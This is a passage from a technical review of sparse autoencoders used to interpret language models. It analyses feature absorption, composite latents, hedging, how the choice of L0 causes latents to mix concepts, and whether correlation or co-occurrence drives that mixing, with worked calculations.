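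Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, some of which were TopK SAEs.

The rate probably understates the problem, since it leaves out partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly, and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later position in the text. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, because "short" always begins with S. Loosely related concepts may show less absorption.

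Features can split without absorption. In a layer 0 SAE, "starts with L" splits into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. Each is easy to interpret, and together they cover the parent feature. Absorption is more misleading because the main latent seems to represent the whole parent feature but has exceptions that nobody would guess from the examples on which it fires.

### Composite latents

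An SAE can also use fewer active latents by merging concepts that aren't parent and child. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) considers an SAE with three latents and three concepts, two of which are common and often appear together, while the third is rare. The SAE could have one latent for each concept, or it could have one for the first common concept alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. With the second dictionary, it would never need two active latents for the common pair, but it would miss the rare concept entirely.

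Till argues this in words, but the condition is easy to work out if the loss is D + λR. Let p₁₂ be the probability that the common concepts appear together and p₃ the frequency of the rare one, and suppose that all the readings are exact. The composite dictionary saves one active latent when the common concepts coincide and one when the rare concept is present. It also adds an error of 1 when the rare concept is present. So it has the lower loss when

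p₃ < λ(p₁₂ + p₃)

When λ = 0.1 and the common concepts appear together on 20% of inputs, the SAE does better by ignoring the third concept if that concept appears on fewer than about 2.2% of inputs.

An ordinary encoder can implement this dictionary. In an example from a commenter on Till's post, the three latents compute A − B, B − A and A + B − 1, where A and B are each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so exactly one latent fires whenever at least one of the two concepts is present.

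The dictionary needs three latents to mix two concepts that aren't in a hierarchy, because each concept also appears alone. A parent and child need only two, since the child never appears without the parent. This explains why Chanin and colleagues found no mixing when they gave an SAE two latents for two correlated concepts, whereas an SAE with just enough latents for a parent and child still absorbs. To mix concepts that aren't in a hierarchy, the SAE needs spare latents or has to stop representing something rarer.

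A latent for "red triangle" is a composite of this kind. In an example from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, every input combines one of five colors with one of three shapes. Eight latents can represent each color and shape separately, with two active per input. A dictionary of composites needs 15 latents to cover every combination, but only one has to be active per input. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) trained SAEs on synthetic data inspired by this example, and the SAEs learned composites. So a wider SAE may use its extra latents for combinations of concepts it could already represent.

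Till suggests that this happens in language models. In an SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. An SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They thought wider SAEs might be getting closer to the model's own, very specific concepts. Till thinks it more likely that the model has separate concepts for "the" and for each mathematical topic, and that the SAE merges them. Both explanations predict more specific latents at greater widths, so observing splitting isn't enough to tell which is right.

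Dorrell's analysis shows where this process ends under an L1 penalty. Suppose an input activates two latents with orthogonal directions, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing at that input gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2. If latents are unlimited, there is always an optimal dictionary with one latent per input. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the decoder bias can share a latent, so the number of latents may stop growing before it reaches the number of inputs. But the number of latents still depends on how many different combinations of concepts appear in the data, not on how many concepts there are.

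### Can both kinds appear in a narrow SAE?

In their hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues contrast hedging and absorption:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents | One concept has a latent and the other doesn't | Both concepts have latents |
| Width | Worse in narrower SAEs | Worse in wider SAEs |
| Encoder and decoder | Mixed in the same way | Mixed differently |
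| Relationship needed | Correlation or hierarchy | Hierarchy |

Researchers can use the row about encoders and decoders to tell hedging from absorption. In hedging, the parent latent's encoder and decoder both gain some of the child. In absorption, the parent latent's encoder gains a negative component of the child, while its decoder contains none of the child. The child latent's decoder gains a component of the parent, but its encoder does not. Because hedging and absorption have opposite effects on the parent's encoder, they can partly cancel, and Chanin and colleagues propose a variant of the Matryoshka SAE based on this idea.

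Mencattini and colleagues object that earlier research limited splitting to wide SAEs, whereas their three-concept model shows that hedging and splitting can both occur in narrow ones. This exaggerates the disagreement, since Chanin and colleagues say only that absorption gets worse with width. The terms also don't match exactly. Mencattini and colleagues' "hedged" latent blends two concepts equally and fires only when both are present, while in the single-latent experiments, a hedged latent for one concept also includes a fraction of another.

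Their main point still holds with partial blends. Suppose "animal" appears alone on 20% of inputs, with "bird" on 5% and with "fish" on 2%, and the SAE has only two latents. The best monosemantic pair is "animal" and "bird", with a rate of 0.32 and a distortion of 0.02. An SAE can instead use one latent for "animal" + "bird" and another for all other "animal" inputs. By the eigenvector calculation, distortion is lowest when the second latent includes "fish" at about 10% of the strength of "animal". This dictionary has a rate of 0.27 and a distortion of 0.018, both lower than the monosemantic pair's.

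The two-latent SAE absorbs birds, which lowers the rate, and hedges on fish, which lowers the error. The kind of mixing therefore depends on whether a particular child has its own latent, not on the width of the whole SAE. A narrow SAE can have latents for a common parent and its most common child, and a wide one will still lack latents for many rare children.

SAEs trained on language models seem to fit this pattern. Chanin and colleagues think practically all such SAEs have fewer latents than there are concepts, which makes them narrow in Mencattini and colleagues' sense. The Gemma Scope SAEs showed absorption at widths of 16,000 and 65,000, and other SAEs trained on the same model had positive hedging scores over the same range of widths.

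Experiments with tied weights support this. A tied latent can't detect "parent minus child" while adding the pure parent to the reconstruction, and *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the weights removed absorption in its toy models. *Broken Latents* (2024) found that this fix fails when there are fewer latents than concepts. Tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something like it. But a tied SAE that is too narrow may also hedge, so it can be hard to tell which kind of mixing these results show.

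Mencattini and colleagues attribute both hedging and absorption to minimizing distortion under a limit on the rate. But hedging doesn't need such a limit. With a single latent, the loss is lowest at a blend of parent and child even when the L1 penalty is zero, because there is no second latent to represent the child. Absorption does need pressure for sparsity, since the monosemantic and absorbing dictionaries for a parent and child both have zero error and differ only in their rates. Their explanation fits best when the budget is so tight that absorption also lowers the error, as in the BatchTopK experiment with 12 concepts.

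## What happens when too few latents may fire

An SAE can have a latent for every concept and still mix concepts if too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE learns the right directions only when its L0 is close to the true L0 of the data, their term for the average number of concepts present per input. If so, L0 can't be chosen freely to trade off shorter codes against lower error.

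### A shortage of ten percent

In the five-concept test described earlier, each concept was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned every concept exactly.

At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each included some of the first concept but none of one another. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the same four latents included a negative amount of the first concept. In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry subtracts a little "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

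The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the concepts. Letting the concept directions overlap slightly made the results noisier but left the pattern the same. The L0 in that version was 1.9, because 1.8 broke the SAE too badly.

### Why the plot favors the wrong dictionary

The larger experiment has 50 orthogonal concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common concept is present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 is 11. (Frequencies falling evenly from 34.5% to 5% would add up to only 9.9, but the errors reported below fit a true L0 of 11.) They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

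| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes concepts, and the latents for common concepts are the worst |
| 11 | Every latent matches one concept |
| 18 | Some latents mix concepts, but many are correct |

To see why training at an L0 of 5 goes wrong, they built a ground-truth SAE with the same L0, whose encoder and decoder directions are the true concepts. On 100,000 inputs, the ground-truth SAE had an error of 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73.

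The first number is close to the value expected from the identity D + R = E|S|. With 11 concepts present on average and five latents active, a monosemantic SAE misses an average of six concepts per input, which gives an error of 6 if every concept has strength 1. The error is a little lower here because the strengths vary around 1 and BatchTopK drops the weakest activations. Only a dictionary that mixes concepts can achieve a much lower error.

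On a sparsity-reconstruction plot, the trained SAEs have lower error than the ground-truth SAE at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents are almost unrelated to the concepts. A researcher who judged training methods by this part of the plot would therefore reject one that always found the correct dictionary.

The plot correctly shows that the mixed dictionary reconstructs better with five latents, but the lower curve doesn't mean that the SAE has found better directions. The problem goes away at the true L0, where training finds the ground-truth dictionary and the two curves meet. So how misleading published plots are depends on whether they cover values of L0 below the true one, and nobody can observe the true L0 directly in a language model.

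### Two concepts and one active latent

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the loss favors mixing. Their first theorem concerns two orthogonal concepts, v₁ and v₂, and an SAE with tied weights, no biases, and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. If the concepts ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest error mixes them.

The proof keeps one latent at v₂ and lets the other point along αv₁ + (1 − α)v₂, rescaled to length 1. At α = 1 this latent is pure, and at α = 0.5 it is an equal blend. Let p₁ be the probability that v₁ appears alone and p₁₂ the probability that both appear. If both concepts have a strength of 1 and the blended latent fires whenever v₁ is present, the average error is

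D(α) = [p₁(1 − α)² + p₁₂(1 − 2α)²] / [α² + (1 − α)²]

The first term is the harm that blending does when v₁ appears alone. The second is the error that remains when both concepts appear.

In the paper's example, p₁ and p₁₂ are both 0.4, and v₂ never appears alone. With separate latents, the SAE loses v₂ whenever both features are present, so the error is 0.4. With a shared latent at α = 0.6, the error is (0.4 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.04) / 0.52, or about 0.154, close to the formula's minimum of 0.153 at α ≈ 0.62.

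However, this blend is best only if the other latent stays at v₂, and a latent for v₂ alone is useless in this example. Suppose the two latents are instead v₁ and (v₁ + v₂)/√2.

- When v₁ appears alone, the readings are 1 and 0.71. The v₁ latent fires and rebuilds the input exactly.
- When both appear, the readings are 1 and 1.41. The merged latent fires and again rebuilds the input exactly.

The error is zero, which separate latents can't achieve when only one may fire. So the best dictionary in the example is polysemantic, consistent with the theorem. It has one pure latent and one fully merged latent, like the absorbing dictionary for a parent and child, whereas the proof uses a partial blend.

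The proof ends by comparing α = 1 with α = 0.5, which gives only the earlier threshold for equal blends. The formula supports the theorem more broadly, because D(1 − t) is approximately p₁₂(1 − 2t) for small t.

### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

The second theorem, mentioned earlier, holds for any number of concepts. If some inputs contain more than K concepts, the monosemantic dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. The proof assumes tied weights and no biases. It starts from two concepts, i and j, chosen so that on some inputs concept j is present and latent i fires, but the cap of K active latents keeps latent j from firing.

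Tilt latent i slightly toward concept j and leave all the other latents alone:

wᵢ = (vᵢ + εvⱼ) / √(1 + ε²)

Let cᵢ and cⱼ be the strengths of the two concepts. The tilt changes the reconstruction only in the plane of vᵢ and vⱼ, and we need to check four kinds of input.

1. Latent i fires, and concept j is present but latent j is cut off. Now wᵢ is the only latent representing either concept. The error is the squared distance from the point (cᵢ, cⱼ) to the line along wᵢ, which is (cⱼ − εcᵢ)² / (1 + ε²). Its slope at ε = 0 is −2cᵢcⱼ.
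2. Latents i and j both fire. Latent j already supplies all of concept j, so the tilt only does harm. The error is ε²(cᵢ² + cⱼ²) / (1 + ε²), which has a slope of zero at ε = 0. This also covers inputs without concept i where the cap leaves room for the tilted latent to fire weakly on concept j. In that case cᵢ = 0.
3. Latent i fires and concept j is absent. The error is ε²cᵢ² / (1 + ε²), which again has a slope of zero.
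4. Latent i doesn't fire. The tilt changes nothing.

If q is the probability of the first case, the slope of the average error at ε = 0 is

−2q × (the average of cᵢcⱼ over inputs of the first kind)

Both strengths are positive on those inputs, so the slope is negative. The tilt can also change which latents the cap allows to fire, but if strengths vary continuously, this happens only on inputs where two readings are nearly tied. The share of such inputs and the change in their error both shrink with ε, so the slope stays the same. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error.

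The slope always favors adding some of concept j and never subtracting it, so the theorem doesn't explain the negative mixing in the five-concept experiment.

The theorem also applies to a TopK SAE whenever some inputs contain more than K concepts. This can happen even when K equals the true L0, because the true L0 is only an average. If the five concepts in the small experiment were independent, 32% of inputs would contain three or more. A TopK SAE with K set to the true L0 of 2 would cut off at least one concept on each of those inputs, so the loss would push it toward mixing.

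BatchTopK mostly avoids this. A batch of 500 such inputs contains about 1,000 active concepts, and an L0 of 2 lets the SAE distribute 1,000 latent activations unevenly across them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK SAEs separately, but they expect their BatchTopK results to apply to them. That seems reasonable for the harm from a low L0, though their theorem gives a reason to doubt that a TopK SAE would learn clean latents at the true L0.

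### When too many latents may fire

Too high an L0 also leads to mixing, but for a different reason. An earlier post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a toy dataset with 20 concepts and a true L0 of about 5, in which one common concept is positively correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE spread the common concept over all the other latents and had no separate latent for it. At an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly off, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but the common concept did not spread over the other latents in the same way.

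The post's explanation is that with extra latents there are many ways to reconstruct the data perfectly. A small example makes this concrete. Suppose there are two concepts, A and B, and two latents, which point along A − 0.2B and B − 0.2A. The SAE can rebuild A alone exactly as

A = 1.042(A − 0.2B) + 0.208(B − 0.2A)

It can do the same for B, and for A and B together, always with positive activations that an ordinary untied encoder can compute. But both latents have to fire even when only one concept is present. If the L0 is high enough to allow this, the error is zero, as it is for separate latents, so training on squared error doesn't favor the separate ones. If the L0 equals the true L0, the SAE can't use the second latent, and the separate dictionary has the lower error.

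When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 11 to 18, the latents became more polysemantic. This is consistent with the monotonicity theorem. Mencattini and colleagues define their tradeoff so that a looser limit on the rate can never raise the lowest polysemanticity available at a given distortion, which is a property of the best SAE in a class. The correct dictionary is still in the class at a limit of 18, since it fires 11 latents on average, and it reconstructs everything with a P of zero. Training produced a different dictionary because it minimizes only the error, and other dictionaries have an error just as low.

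At a low L0, the correct dictionary has a higher error than the mixed one, so even a perfect optimizer would produce the mixed one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think a low L0 is "perhaps even worse" than a high one, and one of their experiments gives this some support. Using the data with 50 concepts, they moved L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then kept it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. They think the mixed latents are a local minimum that is hard to leave. The second SAE might also just need more than 5,000 steps at the correct L0 to recover, although that was long enough for the SAE that started too high.

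The damage from a high L0 seems to depend on the data. An L0 of 18 instead of 11 left many latents correct, while an L0 of 8 instead of 5, a proportionally similar excess, ruined most of them.

### When the SAE is also too narrow

In these experiments the SAE had as many latents as concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-concept data. Such an SAE can lower its error most by representing the 25 most common concepts, so they predicted that the best L0 would be the average number of those concepts present in an input, which is 7.6.

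The SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents, while those with a much lower or higher L0 had more mixed ones. But because of hedging, even the cleanest latents contained some of the 25 missing concepts. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as the data, and should be lower for narrower SAEs.

This matters for language models, which may have an enormous number of rare concepts. According to a reply to a comment about this case on the earlier post, width and L0 are separate problems. Even if there are infinitely many concepts, only a limited number should be active on any one token, so there can still be a best L0. But no L0 will remove the mixing caused by too few latents.

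### Spotting a wrong L0 from the decoder

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the concepts. If many latents have taken in some of the same concept, their directions should be more alike. They measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity:

c_dec = average over all pairs of latents i and j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

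where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. For a correct dictionary of orthogonal concepts, c_dec is 0. Now suppose that in a dictionary of five latents, four have taken in some of the fifth concept, so that each has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Each of the four pairs that include the fifth latent then has a cosine of 0.3, and each of the other six pairs has a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The average is 0.174.

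They prove that if a concept without its own latent gets mixed into at least two otherwise pure latents, c_dec rises above zero. The measure can miss other kinds of mixing. Two latents that point along A + B and C + D are orthogonal, so their c_dec is 0 even though each is an equal blend of two concepts. Duplicate latents, by contrast, raise c_dec without mixing anything.

In the 50-concept experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With the same concepts in 40 dimensions, where their directions had to overlap, the minimum was still at roughly 11. In the 25-latent SAEs, the minimum was at the predicted L0 of 7.6.

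JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve. They were also less sensitive to the sparsity penalty, because a wide range of penalty weights produced an L0 close to 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 automatically by starting high and lowering it during training until c_dec stopped improving. This worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

### Gemma and Llama

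For the language-model experiments, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0, each on 500 million tokens of text. The activations came from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c_dec with sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier using only a few latents can recognize a labeled property of the text. The benchmark has more than 100 such tasks.

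On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, much like the toy curves. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, so the exact position of the minimum was not very informative. In both models, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at around the same L0.

They repeated the comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, training each SAE on a billion tokens. c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between about 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs had lower c_dec and did much better at probing than BatchTopK SAEs. This may be because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, while BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents.

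A single L0 may be too low for some latents and too high for others. To look for this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected layer 12 activations onto the decoder directions of four BatchTopK SAEs. Latents that mix many concepts should overlap a little with almost every input, which spreads the projections out. The projections were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and bunched near zero at 200. At 750 they were bunched even more tightly, but a separate hump of large values also appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, but they couldn't check this against known concepts.

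From these results they estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 is about 200 to 250. Most of the open-source SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents, have an L0 below 100. Newer releases are not much different. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a set of SAEs for a Gemma 3 model, lists target L0s of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. All of these targets are below the Gemma-2-2b estimate, though that estimate may not apply to a different model and other SAE widths.

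The evidence that common L0 values are too low is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is more useful for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one, and that it matches probing performance less well at high L0. They recommend combining it with other tests where those exist. They trained SAEs on only a few layers of two small models, and they assume that concepts are directions.

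Probing doesn't test c_dec in isolation either, because L0 affects how often latents fire as well as their directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the concepts are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 made latents fire on more of the inputs that contained their concept, but also on more of those that didn't. A peak in probing performance could therefore partly reflect the best balance between missed concepts and false detections. No L0 made the latents reliable detectors. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations, but these SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts.

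If most SAEs have too low an L0, this could also affect steering, in which researchers change a model's behavior by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Adding a mixed direction would affect several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in real text, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat and a fish. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is one reason steering with SAEs has often been disappointing. They didn't test this by steering with SAEs trained at different L0 values.

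## Whether co-occurrence or correlation causes the mixing

Two uncorrelated concepts can have a high probability of co-occurrence just because both are common. Researchers disagree about whether co-occurrence or correlation causes mixing. Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation, and in an earlier write-up of the same experiments they concluded that any departure from independence causes it. Mencattini and colleagues reply that the raw probability of co-occurrence is what matters, and that correlation is "at best a proxy" for it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have evidence for both views. Their SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated concepts, but their proof about low L0 requires only co-occurrence.

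The two quantities differ by one term:

covariance of A and B = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)

The last term is how often A and B would occur together if they were independent. Correlation is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the two have the same sign.

If the frequencies of A and B stay fixed, their co-occurrence probability and their correlation rise and fall together, so most experiments on mixing can't separate the two explanations. Parent-child experiments can't either, because the covariance is then P(child) × (1 − P(parent)), which is positive unless the child never appears or the parent is always present. The informative cases are those where concepts co-occur no more often than chance predicts.

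### No mixing at zero correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested such cases with their data of five concepts, each present on 40% of inputs. They kept the L0 at 1.8, slightly below the true L0 of 2, and varied the correlation between the first concept and each of the other four from −0.5 to 0.5. They measured mixing as the average cosine between the first concept and the other four latents. The middle column below follows from the 40% frequencies.

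| Correlation | Inputs with both concepts | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4% | Negative |
| 0 | 16% | None |
| 0.5 | 28% | Positive |

Co-occurrence is not enough to cause mixing. In the middle row, the two concepts coincide on 16% of inputs, yet there is no mixing. The top row shows negative mixing, where co-occurrence would have produced a little positive mixing. In the original experiment, the other four concepts were uncorrelated with one another and also coincided on 16% of inputs, but their latents contained none of each other.

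This result seems to conflict with the theorem that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum when the L0 cap forces the SAE to drop active concepts. An L0 of 1.8 forces it to drop about one active concept in ten. With independent concepts, about two-thirds of inputs contain at least two, so the SAE must often drop one concept while the latent for another fires. According to the theorem, that should be enough to cause mixing. But the theorem assumes an SAE without biases, and the trained SAEs had biases.

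### A counterexample in two halves

Mencattini and colleagues say that their appendix contains a counterexample in which hedging occurs at zero correlation but not at strong correlation. The appendix gives only the general inequalities, without specific probabilities. Examples of both cases are easy to construct, however. The numbers from here on are new calculations, not results from any of these papers.

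For the first half, take three independent concepts, A, B and C, present on 60%, 70% and 70% of inputs. The SAE has two latents and a cap of 2. The best monosemantic dictionary leaves out A, the rarest, for a distortion of 0.60. A dictionary with latents for A + B and C is wrong only when exactly one of A and B is present, so its distortion is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46

Merging B and C instead gives an even lower distortion of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. So merging lowers the error even though every correlation is zero.

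For the second half, let A and B each be present on 1% of inputs and share 40% of their occurrences, so that both are present on 0.4%. Their correlation is

(0.004 − 0.0001) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.39

Suppose C is more common and keeps its own latent. Leaving out either A or B gives a distortion of 0.010. Merging them gives 0.006 + 0.006 = 0.012, because each appears without the other on 0.6% of inputs. Merging is therefore worse here, even though A and B are fairly strongly correlated.

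Whether merging helps in the three-concept model depends on the conditional probability. These examples show that correlation doesn't determine it, and the raw co-occurrence probability doesn't either. If A and B were each present on 0.6% of inputs and still coincided on 0.4%, merging would give a distortion of 0.004, compared with 0.006 for leaving one out. Merging would then be better, even though the co-occurrence probability is the same as before. The more-than-half rule also depends on a conditional probability: swapping B's latent for A + B helps only if A is present in more than half of B's occurrences. Mencattini and colleagues' inequalities also compare probabilities with one another, so their remark that only a high co-occurrence probability matters is too simple.

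### Why rare concepts need correlation

The first half of the counterexample works only because the concepts are so common. If A is present on less than half of all inputs, it can satisfy the more-than-half rule only by being present in more than half of B's occurrences, which is more often than A's overall frequency. A and B are then positively correlated. Positive correlation is therefore necessary for merging such a concept by this rule, though the second example shows that it isn't sufficient.

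How much correlation merging requires depends on the frequencies. If A and B are each present with probability p, and C is at least as common, merging beats leaving one out when P(A and B) > p/2. In terms of correlation, the threshold is

(1/2 − p) / (1 − p)

| Frequency of A and of B | Chance co-occurrence | Co-occurrence needed | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 30% | −0.25 |
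| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 15% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.49 |

If two concepts each occur 60% of the time, merging them can be beneficial even if they are negatively correlated, but if each occurs only 1% of the time, they have to occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance.

A tighter cap makes the condition for {A + B, C} somewhat easier to meet. With a cap of 1 and three independent, equally common concepts, the condition becomes p > (1 − p)², which holds when each concept is present on more than about 38% of inputs. Most concepts in a language model are probably far rarer than that. In *SynthSAEBench*, which imitates language-model data, an average of 34 out of 16,384 concepts are active on each input, so the average concept is present on about 0.2% of inputs.

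Mencattini and colleagues are therefore right that correlation isn't the quantity in their inequalities. But for rare concepts, the inequalities hold only for strongly correlated pairs, and the practical advice would be much the same under either account.

### What the decoder bias changes

The three-concept model has no biases, while the SAEs in the hedging and low-L0 experiments do. Least squares shows how much this matters.

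Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 exactly when A is present, and B has no latent. The latent's decoder direction is A + sB, where s is the share of B mixed in. Without a decoder bias, the SAE returns s units of B when A is present and none otherwise. The value of s with the lowest squared error is the average amount of B on inputs that contain A:

s = P(B given A)

This is positive whenever A and B ever coincide. A negative share is impossible.

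Now add a decoder bias with β units of B. The SAE returns β units when A is absent and β + s when A is present. Each should equal the average amount of B on those inputs, so

β = P(B given not A)

s = P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

If A and B are independent, the two probabilities are equal and s is zero. Otherwise, s has the same sign as the correlation. s equals the covariance of A and B divided by P(A)(1 − P(A)), which is the slope in a linear regression of B on A.

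The one-latent experiments of Chanin and colleagues, in which A was present on 25% of inputs, allow a direct check:

| How B relates to A | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | s without bias | s with bias | What training gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No B in the latent, and 0.2 in the bias |
| Child of A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | About 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Slightly less than for the child |
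| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | A negative amount |

The formula with a bias gives the right sign in every row and predicts the bias of 0.2 in the first row. The formula without a bias fails for independent and negatively correlated concepts. In their earlier write-up, Chanin and colleagues describe the decoder bias as a latent that is always on. It accounts for the average amount of B, so the real latent only has to correct for what A indicates about B.

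The formula predicts the amount of mixing less well. For positively correlated concepts, it predicts half as much mixing as for a child concept, but training gave only slightly less. This is probably because the trained encoder also picked up some of B, so the latent fired more strongly when both concepts were present and weakly on B alone. The formula assumes neither happens.

A second calculation drops this assumption. A one-latent SAE can only output points on a line. Without a decoder bias, the line must pass through the origin, and its best direction is the top eigenvector of the co-occurrence matrix M, as with the parent and child earlier. With a bias, the line can pass anywhere, and its best direction is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, as in ordinary principal component analysis. The covariance matrix is M with P(i)P(j) subtracted from each entry (i, j). An SAE with ReLU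 can reach this optimum if the eigenvector has no negative components, because the latent's readings are then never negative.

| How B relates to A | Share of B without bias | Share of B with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.62 | 0 |
| Child of A | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The column with a bias matches the experiments closely, including the small drop from the child to the merely correlated concept. Without a bias, the correlated concept would have mixed in more strongly than the child. For the independent data in the first row, adding a bias changes the best latent from a heavy blend to a pure one.

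A decoder bias also undoes the first half of the counterexample. The SAE can leave out one of the concepts present on 70% of inputs and put 0.7 of it in the bias, which gives a distortion of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The better merged dictionary, B + C and A, improves only from 0.42 to 0.33 with its best bias, so merging independent concepts no longer gives the lowest distortion. The second half fails even without a bias, because it requires latents to fire completely or not at all. A merged latent with tied weights fires at partial strength when only one of its concepts is present, which halves the distortion from 0.012 to 0.006, below the 0.010 for a pure latent. The strongly correlated pair therefore merges too, at least if there is no strong sparsity penalty on the extra firing.

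### Where negative mixing comes from

A model without biases can't explain why latents subtract concepts. In Mencattini and colleagues' model, latents are plain sums of concepts, so they can't have negative components. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof, the slope is always negative because concept strengths are positive, so the error falls only when the latent tilts toward the missing concept. This contradicts their remark after the proof, which tries to extend the theorem to negative mixing. They write there that correlation determines the sign of the slope, and that for negatively correlated concepts the error falls when the latent tilts away from the missing concept.

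Adding a decoder bias to their argument would give the result they want. When the L0 is too low, the bias can supply a small constant amount of each concept to make up for the occasions when the SAE drops it. BatchTopK applies roughly the same cutoff to every input in a batch, so whether it drops a concept depends mainly on that concept's own strength. There are then three cases:

- If the missing concept is independent of concept i, the SAE drops it about equally often whether or not latent i fires. The bias already supplies the right average, and tilting latent i brings no further gain.
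- If the two are positively correlated, more of the concept is missing when latent i fires, so adding some of it helps.
- If they are negatively correlated, the concept is usually absent when latent i fires. The bias then supplies too much of it, so subtracting some helps.

These are the three results in the varied-correlation experiment. Training the same SAEs with the decoder bias fixed at zero would test this explanation. If it is correct, mixing should appear at zero correlation, and the negative mixing should disappear.

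### A cap on each input

The argument about BatchTopK doesn't carry over to TopK, which applies its cap to each input separately. Suppose concepts A and B are independent, each is present on 40% of inputs, and each has its own latent, but only one latent can be active per input. Suppose also that their strengths vary slightly around 1, so that when both are present, TopK keeps only the latent for the stronger one.

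Both concepts are present on 16% of inputs. A's latent fires on the 24% that contain only A and on half of the 16%, or 32% in total. On a quarter of that 32%, B is present but dropped. When A's latent is silent, B's own latent fires whenever B is present. B is therefore dropped only when A's latent fires, even though the concepts are independent.

If the encoders stay pure, the best decoder direction is A + 0.25B for A's latent and B + 0.25A for B's latent. These directions lower the distortion from 0.16 to 0.12. A decoder bias doesn't help, since on inputs with neither concept the right amount of both is zero. Co-occurrence therefore causes mixing here without any correlation, as Mencattini and colleagues argue. Their analysis concerns TopK SAEs, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no mixing in their experiment on BatchTopK SAEs, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of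 SAE.

Which statistic matters thus depends on the setup:

| Setup | What determines mixing | Can independent concepts mix? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-sum latents, no bias, cap never reached | Whether one concept is present in more than half of the other's occurrences | Only if they are very common |
| One latent, no decoder bias | Co-occurrence probability | Yes |
| One latent with a decoder bias | Covariance | No |
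| BatchTopK with biases, L0 too low | Correlation, in the five-concept experiment | No |
| TopK with a cap that cuts concepts off | How often one concept is dropped while the other's latent fires | Yes |

For SAEs trained on language models, the choice between the two explanations matters less when concepts are rare, because the chance term P(A)P(B) is then tiny. In the example with two concepts each present on 1% of inputs, the co-occurrence probability is 0.0040 and the covariance is 0.0039. Any pair that coincides far more often than chance has a high co-occurrence probability and a high covariance, relative to its frequency.

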